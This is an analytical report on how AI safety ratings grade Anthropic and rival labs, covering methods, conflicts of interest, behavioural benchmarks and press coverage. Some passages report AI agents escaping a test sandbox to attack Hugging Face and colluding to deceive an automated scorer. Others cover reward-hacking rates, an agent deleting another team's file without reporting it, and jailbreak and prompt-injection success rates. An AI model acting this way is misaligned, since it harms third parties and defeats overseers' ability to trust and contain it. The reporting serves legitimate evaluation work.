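The panel's grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from a C in July 2025 to a B- in July 2026, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. The score was already at least 2.55, enough for a C+, in December 2025, before version 3.0. That minimum follows from OpenAI's score of 2.55 in the same edition and the Future of Life Institute's report that Anthropic had the best score in every domain.

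Reviewers probably thought the new policy was better in other ways. Anthropic had added regular Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals. It had also promised outside reviews of the Risk Reports in some circumstances. The panel credited the company for those reviews and for outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

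When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that its current models didn't yet require an outside review, though it was running pilots. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. The review is a real improvement over having none, but the panel had to grade the promise before the review existed.

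New features of the policy can't explain the whole rise, however. Anthropic did not change its RSP between May 2025 and February 2026, yet its score for safety frameworks rose by at least a quarter of a point between the July and December editions of the index. The other companies' grades also suggest another cause.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Framework on the 2026 grading sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
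| Anthropic | C | B- | RSP 3.2 (April 2026) and a separate compliance framework |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Unchanged since April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | Updated April 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | New version, April 2026 |
| xAI | D+ | D | August 2025 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None |

OpenAI got a higher grade for the same document. Z.ai's grade rose without it publishing a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a safety team. Google DeepMind's grade rose as much as Anthropic's, although the panel thought the company had effectively voided its pause commitments. So part of Anthropic's rise probably came from more generous grading.

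Changes in the panel may be one cause. Three reviewers joined and two left between the two July editions, which matters when so few people grade each domain. The sheets also changed. In 2025 the institute reproduced SaferAI's percentages, which put even Anthropic at 35%. In 2026 staff used SaferAI's criteria and evidence but left all the scoring to the panel. Reviewers may well grade a policy more generously when they aren't shown another rater's low score.

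The compliance framework is another possible cause. Anthropic wrote it to meet new legal requirements and published it in December 2025, probably too late to affect that month's index. In it, the company defines a large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework also covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's threshold categories. A reviewer who considered the two documents together could reasonably have given Anthropic a higher grade than the RSP alone deserved.

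Averaging would also have reduced the criticism's effect on the grade. The sentence about undermining safety frameworks came from one reviewer, whose grade the institute averaged with the others. That reviewer may have given Anthropic a much lower grade than a B-, but individual grades are confidential. The domain also has four indicators, none specifically about pausing, and each reviewer chooses how to weight them.

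SaferAI's study of twelve companies can't settle the question because it doesn't score version 3. The pause alone probably wouldn't lower version 3's score much, since SaferAI gives pause commitments so little weight.

The index also lags behind Anthropic's policy revisions. Reviewers received their grading sheets on 3 June 2026 with version 3.2 of the RSP, but version 3.3, which revised one of the weapons thresholds, had taken effect on 26 May. Anthropic issued version 3.4 on 8 July, the same month the grades came out.

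### Military work and the B- in current harms

The Future of Life Institute's index had no indicator for military use until July 2026. About twenty months earlier, in November 2024, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to US defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 it launched models for national security customers that "refuse less" when they handle classified material. The following month it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

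By then, the evidence before reviewers also included a Washington Post report that the US military may have used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, in the February strike on the school in Minab. The institute's evidence sheet put the number killed at 175 to 180, mostly girls aged seven to twelve. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and the military was still investigating. Staff warned reviewers that some items on the sheet came from contested or unverified reports.

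Anthropic defends this work by arguing that democracies need advanced AI to protect themselves from autocratic adversaries, and that the military should make military decisions. It rules out mass surveillance within the United States, which it considers incompatible with democratic values, and fully autonomous weapons, because current models "are simply not reliable enough". It has kept to those limits. When it refused to drop them in February, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American firm, and Anthropic sued.

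The panel criticised the military work, though one reviewer gave Anthropic credit for its red lines. The company's grade for current harms fell from a B- in July 2025 to a C+ (2.43) in December 2025. It rose back to a B- in July 2026, in the first edition in which reviewers considered military work.

This doesn't mean reviewers approved of the military work. OpenAI's grade in the same domain also rose, from a C- to a C, despite the lawsuits against it. Benchmarks make up four of the nine indicators, and both companies did well on them. Without its military work, Anthropic might have got a B.

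The grading scale also gave reviewers little help. A grade of B means "rare moderate failures; high robustness; serious harms well-controlled", and the other grades have similar descriptions. These suit a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or a safeguard that attackers can break, but it is much less clear how to grade a model that does what its military users want in an operation that kills civilians. The model may not have failed technically, and the harm may depend on decisions that neither the company nor the reviewers can see.

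Even a severe penalty for military use would have barely changed the overall score. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, military use would make up about 2% of the overall score, and dropping from an A to an F on it would lower that score by 0.07 points.

Anthropic's lead in the safety ranking is compatible with the questions it faces about a bombed school, although Krishan (2026) saw a contradiction between them in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. A company can do better than its rivals on testing and openness whatever its military customers do. But people who care mainly about military use will learn very little from Anthropic's overall grade, or even from its B-. They will learn much more from the institute's written findings, which include a recommendation that Anthropic set stronger safeguards for military use.

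### Rises and falls that cancelled out

Anthropic's overall score went from 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition to 2.66 in July 2026, but its grades changed in four of the six domains.

| Domain | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | B- | +0.7 |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Current harms | B- | B- | 0 |
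| Information sharing | A- | B+ | -0.4 |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B | -0.7 |

The rises add up to 1.0 and the falls to 1.1, so they nearly cancel out when the institute averages the six domains. A reader who saw only the overall C+ would not know that Anthropic had rewritten its main safety policy and fallen out with the Pentagon that year.

The governance grade fell as much as the safety frameworks grade rose, but the fall probably doesn't reflect worse conduct. Anthropic improved in at least one respect. By July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblower policy, and a year later Anthropic had done the same.

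A more likely cause is that the institute moved lobbying out of this domain in December 2025. Lobbying had helped Anthropic's grade and hurt those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This explanation fits the later grades of those three companies, which were all higher in July 2026 than a year before.

Anthropic's lower grade for information sharing is even weaker evidence about the company. All three leaders fell by one step over the same period, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind both going from a B to a B-. One of the indicators the institute added in December 2025 is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, a demanding standard for companies that are trying to build it.

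Risk assessment is the domain where a change in Anthropic's grade is easiest to connect with something the company did. Anthropic got a C+ in July 2025 and again a year later, but in December 2025 it scored above OpenAI, whose 3.00 was worth a B. Anthropic received credit in July 2025 for its uplift experiments, but these were missing for the model graded a year later. One reviewer called the lack of such trials across the industry "a big threat vector".

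OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell too, so stricter grading may explain some of Anthropic's drop. The length of laboratory studies of biological risk was also a problem for Anthropic, which said when it announced version 3.0 that it has more powerful models by the time researchers finish one. Graders who assess the newest model every six months or so will keep finding that the trial is missing, unless companies delay a release until the results are ready.

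## How independent and how accurate are the ratings?

AI companies write most of the documents that raters use to judge them. The raters also borrow from one another, and some campaign on the issues they grade or have ties to the companies. Not all of this helps Anthropic, and some of it makes surprisingly little difference to the scores. A few newer measures test models directly or grade companies on something else, which provides a partial check on the ratings.

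### Companies supply most of the evidence

The staff of the Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims about themselves, and they call this a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". Only four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are benchmark results, which outsiders can produce by testing the models. For most of the rest, reviewers rely heavily on what a company has published or told the institute, and they also use news stories and lawsuits.

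Companies often pay even their outside testers, which gives testers who hope to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish.

OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the index's latest grades, published in July 2026. A serious failure at the company became public the same month. OpenAI agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

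The panel couldn't have known about the attack, because staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. More recent documents might not have helped much, because OpenAI earned first place for the range of its tests and its work with outside testers, and neither shows whether the company can contain its agents during a test. The panel did find that companies throughout the industry paid too little attention to the related risks of using new models internally.

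A company that doesn't disclose its safety precautions gets much the same grade as one that takes none. A reasonable argument for this is that a company with reassuring test results usually gains by publishing them, so silence is some evidence that it has none. The argument is weaker for security, where publishing details could help a thief. The failing grades for DeepSeek and Mistral therefore show that outsiders have little reason to trust those companies' precautions, but are weaker evidence about what the companies do internally.

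Anthropic would still rank first without the grade for information sharing. The other five letter grades from July 2026 average 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI and 1.80 for Google DeepMind, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks only from 0.45 to 0.42. Excluding that grade doesn't remove the full effect of disclosure, because a company that publishes more also gives reviewers more to credit in the other domains.

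The institute also warns that its index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Much of Anthropic's reputation is about its culture, including whether employees take the risks seriously and whether managers listen to them. The index can't do much to confirm or refute that part.

### Three ratings with some of the same evidence

Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, but these results are not independent, because the Index draws on the other two. The institute that publishes the Index takes its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also gave the institute's staff the evidence behind its ratings. For the indicator on technical safety research, the staff start from AI Lab Watch's list of companies' publications, then add newer work and companies that the list didn't cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit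 that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, helped research whistleblower policies for the Index.

If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would affect about a fifth of the overall score. The index became more independent of SaferAI in 2026, when staff stopped showing the panel SaferAI's percentages.

Without the two domains that use this material, Anthropic's remaining four letter grades average 2.83 and OpenAI's average 2.25. That gap is larger than the one across all six domains, so the borrowed material isn't what puts Anthropic ahead in the index.

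All three raters read the same public documents, so they could make the same mistake. If Anthropic described a precaution in its Responsible Scaling Policy and then neglected it, all three could still give it credit, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic has the best public record of the companies rated, but weaker evidence about work the raters can't see.

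### The institute grades companies on its own campaign

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as rating companies. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it organised the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement.

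Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, so a company can lose credit for declining to fill it in as well as for disagreeing with the institute. Neither is a good measure of how safe the company is, though detailed answers do give outsiders useful information.

The effect on scores is probably small. If all indicators were weighted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on both would gain about 0.13 points, roughly a third of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all returned the survey in 2026, so the survey indicator can't explain the order of the top three.

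The institute's views matter more in the choice of domains. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall score, and the institute included it even though, by its own account, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. People who think superhuman AI is a distant or imaginary danger would give it much less weight, while those who expect such systems within a few years might give it much more.

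Several panelists have also taken public positions on these risks. Stuart Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement and has been an outside adviser to the institute. David Krueger initiated a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. This doesn't make their grades wrong, and people who have studied a danger for years are often the best judges of whether a company has prepared for it. But a panel with a few prominent sceptics would probably have produced a wider range of opinions. The institute concedes that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments".

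The clearest sign of slant is how staff summarised the comments. In the July 2026 report's key findings, "reviewers" argue that companies' retreat from their pause commitments has undermined safety frameworks across the board. In the detailed findings, one reviewer makes that judgment, writing about Anthropic. According to the key findings, panelists also judged the efforts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on existential safety "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, the phrase comes from one reviewer's verdict on Anthropic's plan, which the reviewer also called sensible.

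Other panelists may have written similar things that staff didn't quote, but in both cases the summary is harsher or broader than the detailed findings support. The detailed findings are a better guide to what the panel thought.

### Money and personal ties

Much of the institute's money comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. It also has links to two of the companies it grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, donated $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

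xAI got an F in July 2026 despite Musk's donation. The link to Anthropic is more awkward because Anthropic keeps coming first. There is no sign that Tallinn influenced the results, and the panel has criticised Anthropic severely. But the institute's staff choose the panel, the indicators and the evidence, so readers should know about the connection when they see the ranking.

The institute says it selected the panelists for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't define a conflict in its account of the grading method. Panelist Robert Trager, for example, regularly advises industry leaders and governments, according to his biography in the report. Such work may be harmless or even useful, but a short declaration of interests from each panelist would let readers judge for themselves.

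SaferAI disclosed a different kind of tie. It helped write the safety framework of G42, which got the third-highest total in SaferAI's study of twelve companies. G42 could have scored well without favouritism, because a company that gets help from the people who designed the criteria will tend to write a framework that meets them.

AI Lab Watch was unfunded, so Zach Stein-Perlman had no donor to please. People in his field have been accused of favouring Anthropic, where they have friends. His low score for Anthropic doesn't rule out that bias, because a company can score low and still be ranked too high against its competitors.

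### Would the grades change without the names?

Panelists know which company they are grading. If they already think Anthropic is more careful than the other companies, they may grade it more generously when the evidence is unclear. The index would then partly measure the reputation it is supposed to check.

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence ratings of their individual qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after asking army officers to rate their men on qualities such as intelligence, physique and leadership. The ratings were so closely related that the officers seemed to be rating each quality by their general impression of the man.

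The index's grades are consistent with a halo effect. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains, although the domains cover matters as different as whistleblowing and benchmark scores. SaferAI's researchers, who score many narrow criteria, produced much more mixed rankings in July 2025, with Meta leading two of the four dimensions. This contrast is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a halo effect, because a company with money and a large safety team may do better at most things, and SaferAI's dimensions differ from the index's.

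Other results point the other way, such as OpenAI's lead in risk assessment and the panel's decision to weigh military work only for Anthropic. A strong reputation can make reviewers less forgiving when a company disappoints them.

The institute could test whether Anthropic's name raises its grades with fairly little effort. Staff could remove company names from benchmark results, whistleblower policies and some descriptions of tests, though experts who have already read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would still recognize it. If a second group of reviewers graded the anonymous material and Anthropic's lead shrank, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much its name had added to its grades.

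It could also publish the range of grades in each domain without saying who gave them. Readers now learn about disagreement only when staff choose to mention it. In governance, for instance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F, so any credit for that can't have counted for much.

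### A rubric that asks whether promises are realistic

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed another way to grade companies' policies. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 more specific indicators to help graders apply them.

| Criterion | What the grader has to judge |
|---|---|
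| Credibility | Whether following the framework would keep risks acceptably low |
| Robustness | Whether it would still work if circumstances changed or a protection failed |
| Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically keep its commitments |
| Compliance | Whether responsibilities, incentives and monitoring make employees likely to follow it |
| Empowerment | Whether the people who carry it out have enough access and resources |
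| Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear, complete and explained |
| External scrutiny | Whether outsiders review the framework and check that the company follows it |

Some of these judgments are harder than SaferAI's because a grader must estimate both whether a policy describes a practice and whether it would work. The feasibility criterion is particularly relevant to Anthropic. Its original promise to pause looked strong because it was firm, but a grader in 2023 might have asked whether a company with expensive models and fast competitors could keep it, and might have given a lower grade well before Anthropic gave up the promise.

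Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, experts grade a framework separately. In a Delphi study, they also see the other experts' anonymous grades and reasons, and can then revise their own. In an audit, the graders get access to the company's internal information, which the independent audits under Illinois's new AI law may also allow.

The AI Safety Index is closest to a survey. Adding a Delphi study would take little extra work for a panel of seven and would show where experts still disagree after hearing one another's reasons. Panel members may move towards the majority just to avoid standing out, but the institute could guard against that by publishing the first round of grades as well as the last.

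Neither method would provide more evidence. Experts who discuss the same public documents may understand them better, but only an audit would give them new facts.

### Anthropic is less open about its training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures openness, not safety. It gives a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, including the data and computing power behind a model and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, IBM led the 13 companies with 95 points. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon finished in the middle.

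That looks inconsistent with the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic leads in information sharing with a B+, but the two groups want different information. The institute looks for system prompts, descriptions of how models should behave, voluntary commitments and positions on AI laws. Stanford's researchers also want to know what went into the model.

Anthropic says very little about its training data. The first 18 points in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* concern training data, and the company got three of them. It got one for describing how it acquires data, one for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and one for telling users how their data may be used. It got nothing for the size of its training data because it said the number was proprietary, although one significant figure would have been enough.

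Stanford CRFM was also strict about partial answers. Anthropic described protections for the people who label its data but not their pay, so it didn't receive the point. It had described its instructions to these workers in earlier research papers, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit because it was unclear whether the company still used those instructions. SaferAI had stopped counting research papers for much the same reason.

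Anthropic objected that naming the sources of its licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This is a fair objection, because no one could learn from a list of publishers whether Claude can help make a biological weapon, and IBM's 95 points don't show that IBM has the best plan for controlling superhuman AI. But the same reasoning applies to some of the disclosures that earn Anthropic credit in the AI Safety Index. Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders see part of how a company directs its model, but the model could still be dangerous.

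Anthropic is unusually open about how it wants its models to behave and what risks it sees, but much less open about the data it trained them on. The Stanford result mainly corrects the broader belief that the company is open in general. A legislator worried about biological weapons could reasonably think it is open, while an author worried about copyright could reasonably think it is not.

### How the models behave

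Most of the evidence so far is about what companies say. Behavioural tests are a valuable comparison because a company can't improve its results by rewriting its policy. Their purpose is narrower, though, since they can show that a model cheats or gives dangerous answers but not whether its developer protects whistleblowers or has a plan for more capable systems.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the full tests to check the results.

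One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Faisal links such behaviour to more serious problems, citing Anthropic research from August which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in worse ways.

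| Models | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, which broadly supports the AI Safety Index. xAI does badly on both measures. But OpenAI does better than Anthropic on cheating, with the four lowest rates. The exact gap is uncertain because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

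Gray Swan has conflicts of interest too. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee, which is relevant whenever OpenAI's models rank first. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models were among those it tested. It publishes its data by model and test environment, so readers can at least see where a score came from.

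The companies' ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. A business choosing a model for an agent that handles emails from strangers might care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking.

Gray Swan's public contests come closest to the blind grading that the AI Safety Index lacks. Participants don't know whose model they are attacking when they try to get it to break its rules. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and about 2.8% succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and a model from Nvidia was the easiest, with 11.4%.

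These low percentages can understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attempt to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of success. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 50 times would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an answer that breaks a model's rules may not be much use to a terrorist. But Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

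Other model tests also put Anthropic near the top. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of a project that tracks models' dangerous abilities and safety, reports that risk stayed low over a year for both the Claude and GPT families, but that the risk of losing control of xAI's Grok models rose sharply. As in Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and Anthropic has no clear advantage over OpenAI.

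In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety among the leading models. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the AI Safety Index uses the center's benchmarks as one of its indicators. A year later, the center announced the public statement against Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because the ranking was about how a model behaves and the statement was about what the company is trying to build.

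The day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Lupu reported in *Sustainalytics* (2026) that the ratings firm Sustainalytics considered the company a high environmental, social and governance risk. Such ratings estimate for investors how much these issues threaten a company's value, so they concern danger to shareholders more than danger to everyone else. A company could reduce the danger to shareholders by settling a lawsuit without making its models any safer.

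Models from the same company can also differ widely. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much wider gap than the one between the best models from Google and Anthropic. Customers can't tell from Google DeepMind's overall grade of C which of its models to avoid.

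## How have journalists, companies and lawmakers used the grades?

Few people read the grading sheets, so most learn about the ratings from the news. Reporters have mostly used the grades to show that the whole industry is doing badly. Companies answer the Future of Life Institute's survey more often than they did at first, but they rarely discuss their own results. Lawmakers have started to require audits, apparently without relying on the grades.

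### Low grades make the news

Chow opened TIME's 2024 story on SaferAI's first ratings by reporting that top AI companies had inadequate safety measures, and called xAI the worst offender. Chow reported Anthropic's first place in the fifth paragraph. When TIME covered SaferAI and the AI Safety Index together in July 2025, the first sentence cited "unacceptable" levels of risk management.

Reporters treated the index's December 2025 edition much the same way. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* began with the claim that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks. In Fortune's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, Kulp (2025) joked that tech companies wouldn't want to stick this report card on the fridge.

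By July 2026 several companies had weakened their pause commitments, which gave journalists a new angle. Axios and the public radio programme Here & Now both led with this, and the Here & Now segment appeared online as WKNO FM's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The news agency AFP gave Anthropic's top score more prominence in a story that eNCA ran as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

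| Date | Story | Leads with | Anthropic's rank and grade | Explains the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Chow, TIME | Low ratings | Both | Yes |
| July 2025 | TIME | Low ratings | Both | Yes |
| July 2025 | Semafor | Low ratings | Neither | Yes |
| December 2025 | The Independent | Low grades | Rank only | No |
| December 2025 | Kulp, Fortune | Low grades | Both, but loosely | Yes |
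| July 2026 | Axios | Retreat from pledges | Both | Yes |
| July 2026 | AFP, on eNCA | Industry failure in the headline, Anthropic's rank in the opening | Both | Yes |
| July 2026 | Here & Now, on WKNO FM | Retreat from pledges | – | – |

Five of the eight stories led with low grades and two with the retreat from pledges. Only AFP led with Anthropic's rank, and its headline was about failure. The last two columns leave out Here & Now, a radio segment with a very short written summary. Of the other seven stories, four clearly gave both Anthropic's rank and its grade, and six explained at least roughly how the rater worked. Kulp wrote that the top three companies had "an overall grade of C+ or C", so readers couldn't tell which company got which grade.

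This is a small sample of stories found through searches. The Future of Life Institute lists many other outlets that covered its earlier editions, including The New York Times, The Economist, CNBC and IEEE Spectrum, and some may have framed the grades differently.

Four more headlines from the same searches were evenly split between poor results and Anthropic's standing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), a Reuters story, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with poor results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* led with the rank, though its full headline also included the fact that no company got more than a C+. The fourth was from Krishan's newsletter, which contrasted Anthropic's position as the "safest" company with the bombed school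 in Iran.

This coverage gives little support to the worry that a rating would improve Anthropic's reputation by repeatedly announcing that the company came first. Semafor even used SaferAI's results against that reputation, citing Anthropic as a company that promotes AI safety but lacks strong risk management. Because Semafor left out the ranking, its readers didn't learn that Anthropic had done better than the others. A story like this corrects the belief that Anthropic is safe, but it doesn't help anyone choosing between Anthropic and xAI.

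### Two accounts of the July 2026 grades

Axios opened by reporting that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. It then gave Anthropic's rank and C+ grade and named the company among the four that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. AFP opened with Anthropic's top score and said in the same sentence that the industry was failing to deal with existential threats. It reported the panel's criticism of Anthropic's military work but didn't mention the pause commitments.

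Both stories include Anthropic's first-place grade of C+, but only the Axios story includes the fact that the company had also weakened the central promise of its safety policy. That makes the Axios story the better check on Anthropic's reputation.

Both stories repeated the overstated lines in the institute's summary. Axios wrote that the panel thought the weaker commitments had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and AFP wrote that efforts across the board were "entirely inadequate", although each judgment came from one reviewer. The reporters' trust in the summary was understandable, but their stories show how much the institute's wording of a few sentences can affect news coverage.

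Reporters added some mistakes of their own:

- AFP placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when it was the other way round. Earlier in the same story, it had correctly placed DeepSeek just behind xAI in seventh.
- The Independent described the graders as experts "at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute", although they are an outside panel. Its headline promised to reveal the "most harmful" AI, but the index grades companies' practices and doesn't measure how much harm each AI does.
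- Semafor wrote that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024, when SaferAI had in fact changed both its criteria and the evidence it counted.

TIME was more careful on that last point, reporting that SaferAI's more detailed method accounted for some of the differences between the two years. It also gave a reason for Anthropic's lower score. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process".

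Only three of the seven written stories told readers about the raters' interests. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Kulp mentioned the institute's statement against superintelligence. Chow reported in 2024 that SaferAI got most of its money from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and from Jaan Tallinn, but didn't mention that Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so two of the three raters that put Anthropic first have ties to one of its investors. There is no sign that Tallinn influenced SaferAI's scores.

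### What happens after the news cycle

A grade does more to correct a reputation if reporters keep mentioning it after it stops being news. Two later stories suggest that they often don't. On 23 July 2026, about two weeks after the index came out, Fox Business published Revell (2026), *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*. The headline and summary present Anthropic as the company asking for rules and include a warning from Logan Graham, who leads its frontier red team, that models can hack systems and blackmail users. They don't mention that outside experts had just given the company a C+.

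In the summary of its article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026), ABC News is more sceptical and asks what technology leaders have to gain from warning about their own systems. This is also a check on reputation, but it questions the companies' motives without using evidence from a rating.

Checking only headlines and summaries is a crude test because it can miss a grade mentioned later in the article. But headlines and summaries are what most people see, and they shape people's general impression of a company.

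### Who answers the survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the clearest record of how companies have responded to its index, because they must decide each time whether to take part. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest. In July 2025, the institute published replies from three of seven companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

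| Edition | Replied | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Five of eight companies, including every US company except Meta | Meta and two of the three Chinese companies |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering any of the survey's questions, so its lead didn't come from the survey. OpenAI and even xAI were more cooperative, so the company with the best reputation was not the one most willing to answer questions.

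Tegmark saw the 2026 response as progress, telling Axios, "It shows that they care." More companies replied than in July 2025, but the number had stopped rising by 2026, when five of nine replied, compared with five of eight in the previous round. Meta had started replying and xAI had stopped.

In July 2026 the five companies that replied to the survey ranked above the four that didn't. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the edition where it started replying, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the one where it stopped. The credit for replying is too small to explain these changes. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, while Meta's score rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52.

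The survey probably matters more indirectly, through details that reviewers can credit in other domains. Companies with more safety work to describe are probably also more willing to describe it.

### What companies say about their grades

Google DeepMind has defended itself most often. In July 2025 it told TIME that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured" in the two reports. This was a fair complaint about SaferAI, which had stopped counting anything outside a company's safety framework, but a weak one about the index, because the institute had just invited Google DeepMind to describe its unpublished work in a survey. Google DeepMind didn't reply to that survey, though it did reply to the next one.

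Other companies mostly responded with general reassurance or not at all. In December 2025, OpenAI told The Independent that it worked with independent experts to build strong safeguards and rigorously tested its models. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" to Reuters, in the story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Anthropic, the top-ranked company, seems to have said almost nothing publicly about whether it thinks its grades are fair. It didn't immediately respond to TIME in July 2025 or to Reuters that December, and The Independent asked for its comments but printed none. Reporters often give companies only a few hours to respond, so this is weak evidence of reluctance.

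Mistral made the most substantial objection after it came last in July 2026. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open-weight models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

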